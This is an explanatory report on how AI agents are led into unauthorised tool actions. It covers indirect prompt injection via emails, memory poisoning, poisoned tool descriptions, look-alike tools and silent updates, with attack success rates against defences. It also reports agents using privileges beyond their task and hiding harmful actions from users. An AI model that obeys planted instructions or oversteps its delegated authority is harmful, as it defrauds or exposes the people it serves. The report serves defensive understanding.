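# Unauthorised actions by AI agents: how authorisation is bypassed or manipulated through tools, and what audit trails and regulation can do about it

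## How an agent's action is authorised

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using ordinary software tools such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment service. Companies use agents to answer mail, correct records and pay bills, and give them the authority they need to do so. An action is unauthorised when the agent uses this authority to do something that nobody entitled to approve it has approved. Outsiders can cause this by planting instructions in text that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection) or by manipulating the tools it depends on. Sometimes an agent oversteps its task with no outsider involved.

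*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) traces many of the risks of cloud-hosted agents to tools with too many privileges and credentials that the agent can easily reach, rather than to new kinds of software flaw. Such failures seldom look like a break-in, because money can go to the wrong account even when the credential is genuine and every component works as intended. The number of tools is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

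A tool call is an agent's request for a system outside the model to read, change, send or run something. Action authorisation is the decision whether to allow a particular tool call for a given person, task and moment.

### An agent that pays invoices

An invented wholesaler runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What the software lets the agent do | What the wholesaler gave it the tool for |
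|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Open any message in the accounts mailbox | Finding invoices and suppliers' replies |
| Read supplier records | See every supplier's contacts, bank account, orders and deliveries | Comparing an invoice with what arrived |
| Change supplier records | Overwrite any field, including the bank account | Entering corrections that accounts staff have confirmed |
| Send mail | Write to any address | Asking suppliers about unclear invoices |
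| Pay invoice | Transfer up to €5,000 per invoice to any account without approval; a larger sum waits for a named person | Paying for goods that the wholesaler ordered and received |

The middle column lists the agent's technical access, meaning what the systems will do if the agent requests it. The right-hand column lists its delegated authority, meaning the limited power to act that the wholesaler has given it. In every row the access is wider than the authority, and software enforces the limits of that authority only if someone builds a check for them.

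### The path of a tool call

For example, a head of accounts instructs an agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. The program that runs the agent, called the host, passes this instruction to the model, along with the name and purpose of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model outputs text, and when it selects the payment tool, that text is a structured call containing the tool's name and values for the amount, the receiving account and the invoice number. The host then sends the call on, so the model has no direct contact with the bank.

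The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this exchange, lets agents discover and call external tools and data sources. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, it began at the AI company Anthropic and moved in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. An MCP server offers a tool to agents, and an MCP client on the host's side sends it requests. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* gives an example call under the July 2026 version. The request contains the method ("tools/call"), the tool's name (a search), the argument ("otters"), and a block with the protocol version and the client software's name and version. The example does not identify the person who asked or the task the call serves.

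A protected tool also requires a credential. For this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on OAuth, an existing authorisation standard for issuing and delivering access tokens, which are pieces of data that a program presents with a request to show that it is authorised. Under the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an authorisation server interacts with the user where necessary and issues the token, which the client presents on behalf of the resource owner. The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass a client's token through to another service, because the last service in the chain can infer very little from a token that works everywhere.

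These protections have a large exception, because authorisation is optional for Model Context Protocol implementations. Servers that connect to the client locally take their credentials from the surrounding computing environment instead. Goel calls this kind of authority "ambient", meaning that every tool running in the environment inherits it, whatever the reason for the call.

The receiving service checks the credential, carries out the transfer and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's input. The model then uses this result to choose its next step, and the loop may repeat many times before the head of accounts receives an answer. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them without a person triggering the call. It recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but does not prescribe how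 a product should provide for this.

### Who is calling, and whether the call is allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation settles whether that party may have what it requests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already defined the two terms separately in its glossary. It described authorising as granting someone access to certain information, which suggests a permission that an administrator sets up in advance. Surapani and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a decision about each request at the moment the agent makes it. An agent needs both kinds of authorisation. The wholesaler must first have given it a payment tool, and someone or something must then decide whether this payment fits the purpose for which the wholesaler provided the tool.

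A valid token is only a partial answer to the second question. OAuth tokens carry scopes, short labels for kinds of access. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task, the permitted recipient or the limits on content. Newer extensions help by letting a token carry details of a single transaction, but someone still has to turn "pay this week's supplier invoices" into details that a machine can check, and there is no agreed method for doing this.

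The gap also matters within a single company, where people have different permissions. Goel describes an agent that serves developers across an organisation using the organisation's own credentials. A developer who cannot open a code repository can ask the agent, which has access, to fetch its contents. In the wholesaler's case, a warehouse clerk with no authority to make payments could have a bill paid by writing to the agent, if the payment service checks only the agent's credential. The service would have authenticated the agent correctly, but nobody would have checked whether the clerk had any authority to delegate to it.

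### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, least privilege and complete mediation, recur in much of the writing about agents and access. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when misuse is suspected. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request.

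In stating the second rule, Saltzer and Schroeder warned about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result becomes outdated when someone's authority changes. The problem has become more pressing with agents, whose tasks can run for hours or days. For long chains of agents that hand work to one another, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that withdrawing permission mid-task must interrupt the agents already at work, so a check at the start is not enough. If the head of accounts cancels the payment run on Wednesday but the agent's token is valid until Friday, only a fresh check before each payment will stop the payments.

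Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which least privilege can be applied, and the wholesaler could use all of them. During a payment run, it could hide the tool that changes supplier records. It could let the agent call the payment tool only at the step that needs it, and only with an account number already on file. It could return only the fields needed for a comparison, rather than the whole record. And if the main agent passes attachments to a sub-agent that extracts amounts and invoice numbers, the sub-agent does not need to be able to make payments.

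Each of these restrictions reduces an agent's flexibility, which is what people buy agents for, so developers tend to grant broad access at the outset. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it goes into service. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and a job that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely, turning to a command shell, a far more powerful tool that it did not need. Ten runs with one model cannot establish a rate for agents in general, but they show that an agent may use privileges its task does not require.

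### The confused deputy

A program with no spare privileges can still go wrong if it legitimately needs two kinds of authority and cannot keep them apart. The standard example is a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which Hardy calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory named SYSX. Anyone using the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in its own file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory.

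The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler held a licence for the directory, so the operating system let it write over the file, and the billing information was lost.

The operating system checked that the compiler could write to SYSX, but not that the user could. Hardy argues that the obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. A ban on the billing file would have left every other sensitive file in SYSX exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. He concludes that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

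That is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. If the user had needed to give the compiler such a ticket instead of a file name, the trick would have failed because the user had no ticket for the billing file.

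Surapani and colleagues retell the story with invoices. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text from an outsider that requests a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Nothing checked the payment against the original task when the main agent handed over the work, and the payment service had no way to check whether an outsider's text had prompted the request.

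The agent is in some ways a worse deputy than the compiler. Fixed code determined what the compiler did with a file name, whereas a model's choice depends on everything in its context and can differ from one run to the next. Hardy's user had to enter the name in the field provided for it, but with an agent, a sentence in an email can have the same effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt or instruction. Not every wrong payment fits this pattern, however. If an agent misreads a date and pays the same invoice twice, it has made a mistake, but nobody has exploited its authority.

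### Layers of authority

Identifying on whose behalf an agent acts requires names for the parties, which Surapani and colleagues arrange in five layers. The first is the human user, here the head of accounts, whose request starts the work. The second is the organisation that deploys the agent, here the wholesaler. It selects the tools, supplies the credentials and sets the rules, and it can forbid a payment that its head of accounts has requested. The third layer is the main agent, which plans the work, and the fourth is any sub-agents to which it assigns parts of that work. The fifth is the tool endpoints, here the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank's payment service.

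Authority should narrow each time it is delegated. The main agent should have less than the head of accounts, and the sub-agent that reads attachments should have less than the main agent. Content takes other routes through the same system, often upwards, as when a supplier's message passes from the mailbox to the model. The agent needs permission to open the mailbox, but the mailbox also supplies text from people with no authority in the company. An authorisation check based only on the permissions passed down will miss that text's influence on the agent's action.

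Older access control handles this arrangement badly because it could usually treat the party requesting an action, the party choosing it and the party holding the credential as one. When a clerk logs into an accounting program and presses "pay", the clerk requests the payment, chooses it and holds the login, and the program offers a fixed set of operations. With an agent, the head of accounts makes the request, the model chooses the action, the host holds the credential and the bank receives the request. Any of these parties may belong to a different organisation. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, similarly observes that a typical MCP deployment is no longer a simple interaction between a user and an application.

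Surapani and colleagues accept that companies have run automated accounts and software robots for decades, and that none of the security principles they apply is new. But they argue that a conventional automated account runs a stable program against resources fixed beforehand, so an administrator can judge the program once and grant what it needs. An agent interprets its instructions anew each time, and its range of action changes whenever someone adds a tool. That seems right, and it explains why the usual schemes fall short. A role such as "accounts clerk" is too broad to distinguish one payment from another. Schemes that weigh finer attributes, such as the purpose of a request, depend on someone supplying those attributes reliably, and if the model supplies the purpose, the check relies on the component it should restrain.

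MCP's maintainers treat agent authorisation as unfinished. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for enterprises among the protocol's five priority areas for coming releases.

### One payment as a decision

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven elements: the chain of principals (the parties whose authority or accountability is at stake), the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope, the time and the provenance (evidence of where the content behind the call came from). They offer the list as a shared vocabulary, not a formal model. On Wednesday the wholesaler's agent proposes to pay a packaging supplier €3,180. The list shows how much a sound decision about even this small payment has to take into account.

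| Element | In this payment | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Head of accounts, wholesaler, main agent, payment service | The head of accounts may order payments, and no party has widened the power on the way |
| Operation | Pay an invoice | The task includes paying as well as reading |
| Target | The wholesaler's business account at its bank | The agent may draw on this account |
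| Arguments | €3,180; the supplier's bank account; invoice 2291 | The amount matches an order that arrived, and the bank account matches the supplier record |
| Scope | This week's supplier invoices, up to €5,000 each without approval | The invoice belongs to this week's run and lies under the limit |
| Time | Wednesday, in a task that runs from Monday to Friday | Nobody has cancelled the task or already paid the invoice |
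| Provenance | Amount from the supplier's email; order, delivery and bank account from the supplier record, where a clerk last changed the account in March | The choice of bank account does not rest on an email alone |

All seven conditions hold, so the payment is legitimate. The model's own proposal to pay does not count towards authorisation in the table. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as an input to authorisation, not the authorisation itself, so they want an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call. The audit trail, the ordered record of what the agent did, on whose authority and after which checks, should then record the outcome.

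The bank can verify only a few of the rows. It knows the credential, the account to debit and the amount, but it doesn't know about Monday's instruction, the packaging that arrived, or who last edited the supplier record. That last gap matters because the agent has a tool that changes those records. Suppose the agent had changed the supplier's bank account number an hour before the payment, after reading an email. The credential would still be valid, the amount would still be under the limit, and the account number would still match the record, so only the provenance row would be different.

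## Instructions injected through content the agent reads

An email can lead the wholesaler's agent to change a supplier's bank account because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form. The host gives the model a single sequence of text containing the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), the request from the head of accounts and every email the agent has opened, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but training only makes the intended behaviour likely. Nothing inside the model reliably stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next tool call.

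Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix, because language models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

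An agent also can't ignore every request in the material it reads. A supplier may properly ask for a reply, correct an order number or announce a new contact, and the wholesaler bought the agent to deal with such messages. The right response depends on whether the sender is entitled to make the request, which often can't be determined from the wording of an email.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on the model's abilities and safety) that a single planted text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

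### From a supplier's email to a payment

Suppose a fraudster knows which company supplies the wholesaler's packaging.

1. The fraudster writes to the accounts mailbox in the supplier's name. The message contains an ordinary question about invoice 2291 and a passage meant for the agent, which makes a change of bank account look like a routine part of processing the invoice. This takes no password, since anyone may write to the mailbox.
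2. The agent opens the message during Wednesday's payment run. The mail server checks that the agent may read the mailbox and returns the full text.
3. The host adds the message to the model's input, alongside the request from the head of accounts. Nothing outside the model keeps track of which words came from a stranger.
4. The model outputs a call to the tool that changes supplier records, with the fraudster's account number as an argument. The call is correctly formed, and the host sends it on.
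5. The supplier database checks the agent's credential, which covers every field, but no software checks that accounts staff have confirmed the change.
6. The agent finds that the account number matches the altered record and pays the fraudster €3,180.

A check at the database before the change was made would have stopped the fraud, even with the model fully deceived. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a machine learning problem. The fraudster uses the agent as a "confused deputy", tricking it into acting with the authority of the head of accounts.

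The head of accounts may notice nothing, because people tend to read an agent's final answer and not the list of its tool calls. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested for this concealment in a public competition at Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and planted text causes it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work, just as a change to a supplier record looks normal during a payment run.

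### The routes by which planted text arrives

Planted text can reach an agent by several routes, and each one crosses a different boundary.

| Form | Where the text enters | Boundary it crosses | Whose authority the attacker borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's own message | Between a user's requests and the organisation's rules | The organisation's |
| Indirect injection | An email, file or web page that the agent reads for a task | Between outside content and the user's request | The user's |
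| Persistent injection | The agent's memory or a shared document store | Between one task and later tasks | That of the person whose later task retrieves the text |
| Injection between agents | A message or result from another agent | Between one agent's input and another agent's instructions | That of the person or organisation the receiving agent serves |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. At the wholesaler, a warehouse clerk might persuade the agent to ignore a rule that only accounts staff can order payments. If that rule exists only in the system prompt, no other control enforces it when the model fails to follow it.

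An injected instruction can outlast the email that carried it if the agent saves it to memory. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that a false fact or instruction, planted once, may resurface weeks later in a conversation unconnected to the attacker. The wholesaler's agent might save a note that the supplier's new bank details are confirmed. When a different clerk starts a payment run the following month, the agent retrieves the note, which now looks like the company's own record. Nobody checked, before the agent saved the note, whether a stranger's email could establish a fact for later tasks. Kasabji adds that attackers do not yet use the technique widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

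Planted text can pass from one agent to another in a message or a finished piece of work. If the wholesaler's sub-agent returns free text about an attachment instead of only an amount and an invoice number, instructions in the attachment can reach the main agent, which has the payment tool. OpenAI tested a related situation by giving agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed the posts in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed its unauthorised instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

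Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security company Ox Security found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

### Cases in working products

Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2025, as proof that instructions hidden in an email can work against a deployed product. Copilot can read, summarise and sort a company's email, and the messages it was allowed to read could also influence what it did. François Deruty, operations director at the security company Sekoia and formerly of France's national cybersecurity agency, told Clubic that defences have since adapted but that the principle still holds.

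Clubic also reports a case in which an injected agent could change a company's defences. Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, described a firm that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. Intruders planted text in data that the logs recorded. When an agent read the text, it stopped logging activity from the intruders' address. After the attack, another message made it resume normal work. The agent needed to read logs for its job, but it could also change what they recorded without a separate check. Merveille did not name the firm, so his account is the only source for these details.

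Researchers continue to find such weaknesses in current products. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, each in a different way. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to agents' stored memory.

### From demonstrations to success rates

Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated attacks on systems that included GPT-4. Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it works. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, gave researchers a common way to measure this. An agent uses tools to carry out everyday tasks on data that contains planted instructions, and the test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

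The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was much larger. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools, such as the wholesaler's, were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

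Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a fraudster would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast for real deployments. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent, as a fraudster posing as a supplier could.

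Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Those that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from how developers generally train models to follow instructions, and they call for defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model.

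### Defences in and around the model

Developers have tried to make models more resistant to injected instructions in three main ways. They can mark untrusted text to give the model a cue about which words to obey. They can train the model to rank instructions by source and keep to the user's task when it meets an injection. Or they can add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies incoming text as safe or suspicious before the agent acts on it.

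All of these defences looked strong when researchers tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the defence into account and keeps revising the text based on the results. Some attacks came from automated search and reinforcement learning, and others from a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

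| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
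| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |

The defences had been good at recognising existing attacks. On AgentDojo's fixed set, attack success rates had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, against the filters, access to the detector's confidence score, so their results reflect a determined attacker rather than an average one. The researchers still recommend filters as a limited layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

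Many of the injected texts that worked contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop legitimate messages. At the wholesaler, it might hold back every email that mentions a bank account, including the genuine ones.

Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed and generating new attacks during training brought real robustness. OpenAI took that approach with GPT-6 Astra, using an automated attacker to generate the attacks.

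Even then, the defence relies on a model's judgement of a text, and an attacker can keep searching for one it misjudges. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, conclude that "the model is never the control". Some designs, including Microsoft's FIDES (mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*), aim for a firmer guarantee by restricting where untrusted data can flow.

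### A small rate and many attempts

PYMNTS also cites a 1% success rate that Anthropic measured for an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk. Even a rate this low matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% after 100. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but emails cost almost nothing to send, and 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

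Real attempts are not independent, and the published rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as measured | If attempts were independent | Reported by |
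|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | About 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | About 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | About 3% | Anthropic |

The gap arises because success rates differ widely between situations, which an average doesn't show. Anthropic ran 200 injection attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking (in which the model reasons at length before answering) and without safeguards. About 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, all of them in a single scenario, where the rate was roughly 7.5%. A company cannot tell in advance which kind of situation its own agent presents.

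Attackers can also benefit when attempts are not independent. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had once worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. A fraudster who has found a text that works on one company's payment agent can send it to every company that uses the same product, with a much higher chance of success than the average rate.

### Whether better models are closing the gap

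The strongest evidence for optimism comes from browser agents. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's reading of Anthropic's figures. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports 3.7%. With safeguards that inspect both incoming text and outgoing tool calls, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI reports similar progress. In its internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

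These large, rapid improvements make casual attacks much less profitable, but they do not ensure that an agent takes only authorised actions. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The browser result also depends partly on a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so it is weaker evidence of the model's own resistance than it appears. A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Claude Mythos 5 let through fewer than 0.5% of attacks in Anthropic's coding test but 29.7% in the browser test without safeguards, where the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 let through 0.9%.

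More capable models are not reliably more resistant to injection. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically non-significant correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's system card, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a company may take on many times the risk by choosing one model over another.

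Buyers should also be careful when comparing developers' figures. GPT-5.6 Sol fails within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, because the two companies used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with them. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it is adding a three-week public contest against agents in the software that customers use, which should measure the practical risk better than tests of a model on its own.

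OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. When an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can do. The wholesaler's agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination that Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against.

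## Manipulated tools and chains of permitted calls

An agent can take an unauthorised action even when none of the emails it reads is deceptive. One of its tools may behave differently from its description, or calls that the wholesaler would allow individually may combine into something it would refuse. Tool-chain manipulation is the deliberate use of an agent's tools, their descriptions, their outputs or the order in which calls combine to steer it into such actions. In all of these cases, a check that the credential is valid and the tool is permitted will pass.

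### What a tool's description can do

The model selects tools based on the descriptions in its input, which normally doesn't include the tools' code. Anyone who writes a tool description therefore writes part of the model's input, even for tasks that never use the tool. Surapani and colleagues count these descriptions as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must be correct for the system to be secure.

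Suppose the wholesaler adds a sixth tool, from an outside developer, that looks up suppliers' VAT numbers. The tool has no access to money, but the developer has slipped a passage into its description that presents it as the proper source for suppliers' bank details too. During Wednesday's run, the agent asks the VAT tool for the packaging supplier's account number and passes the answer to the payment tool. This attack, called tool-description poisoning, resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the text arrives with the tool's interface and is present in every run. The agent treats the developer's text as guidance from the wholesaler, nobody has checked the description against the tool's purpose, and the payment service does not check the account number against the supplier record.

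A tool's description can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If the wholesaler's agent can choose between two VAT tools, it may pick the one with the more persuasive description, regardless of quality. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions that leaves out persuasive language.

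Other descriptions are incomplete. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a message-sending function whose interface doesn't specify permitted recipients, side effects or how long the tool keeps the content. Descriptions can also become outdated when the code changes. Without any bad intent, a developer might change a tool to send messages instead of saving them as drafts, and forget to update the description. An agent using the tool would then send messages while taking what looks like a harmless preparatory step.

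### When each manipulation enters

| Manipulation | When it enters | What the agent or its owner wrongly trusts | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | When the host loads the description into the model's input | That the text only describes the tool | Comparison of the text with the tool's job |
| Look-alike name | When a person or the agent picks a tool from a registry | That a familiar name means a familiar publisher | Verification of the publisher |
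| Silent change | When the developer releases a new version after the review | That today's tool is the one somebody reviewed | Comparison with the reviewed version |
| Code that no longer matches the interface | When the developer changes the code and leaves the description alone | That a call has only the effects described | A test of what the code does |
| Compromised component | When an attacker takes over a genuine tool or a package it loads | That the tool is still under its maker's control | A limit on what the tool can lead the agent to do |

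The agencies use the term "squatting" for when an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate name or one close to it. A careful buyer may spot the odd spelling, but when an agent searches a registry for tools while it works, no person reads the name before the first call.

A change to a tool can go unnoticed because the tool keeps working. Suppose the wholesaler sends email through a third-party developer's MCP package, which someone reviewed before installing it. A later release adds a line of code that secretly copies every outgoing message to an outside address. If the package updates automatically, the wholesaler is now running code it has never reviewed. The agent cannot detect this because it makes the same calls as before and the messages still reach their recipients.

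The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use a procurement scenario to show the effect of a compromised component. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. These actions trigger no alarm, and the logs look legitimate because each action ran under a trusted identity.

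"Inherits" can mean two things here. A tool can steer the agent through the results it returns. Or, if it runs in the agent's computing environment, it may have the ambient authority that Goel describes and be able to use the agent's credentials. Either way, the danger depends on the agent's authority and hardly at all on the tool's purpose. The wholesaler should therefore examine the VAT lookup as strictly as the payment tool as long as one agent uses both.

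### How many tools there are

Many tools are available, and most come from developers a buyer will not know. Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted 177,436 tools in *How are AI agents used?*, the figure Surapani and colleagues cite. Stein collected possible MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery. A language model removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 servers remained.

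The total is a lower bound, because it leaves out tools that companies build for themselves or distribute elsewhere. It also does not measure danger, since Stein did not test the tools for malicious behaviour. Stein identified the tools from each server's documentation, and collected that documentation only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. The study therefore cannot show how often a tool's code differs from its documentation or how often a tool changes afterwards, both of which matter for manipulation.

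The stakes have risen quickly. The number of public servers with a tool that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the whole period, tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads count installations, not calls, so they are a better measure of what developers try out than of daily use.

The servers that Stein classes as official, which are published by registered companies, supply fewer than 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A buyer who accepts only official servers would therefore lose more than 95% of the tools, but the excluded servers account for less than half of downloads. Reviewing those servers is getting harder, partly because AI agents now help to write them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025, and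 Stein warns that tools may be created faster than humans can oversee them.

### Malicious skills in the OpenClaw registry

The largest documented case of poisoned agent add-ons involves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users extend it with add-ons called "skills", which they find on a marketplace called ClawHub. According to *ClawdPwned*, a study of the skills repository, skills give an agent access to tools, credentials and system resources.

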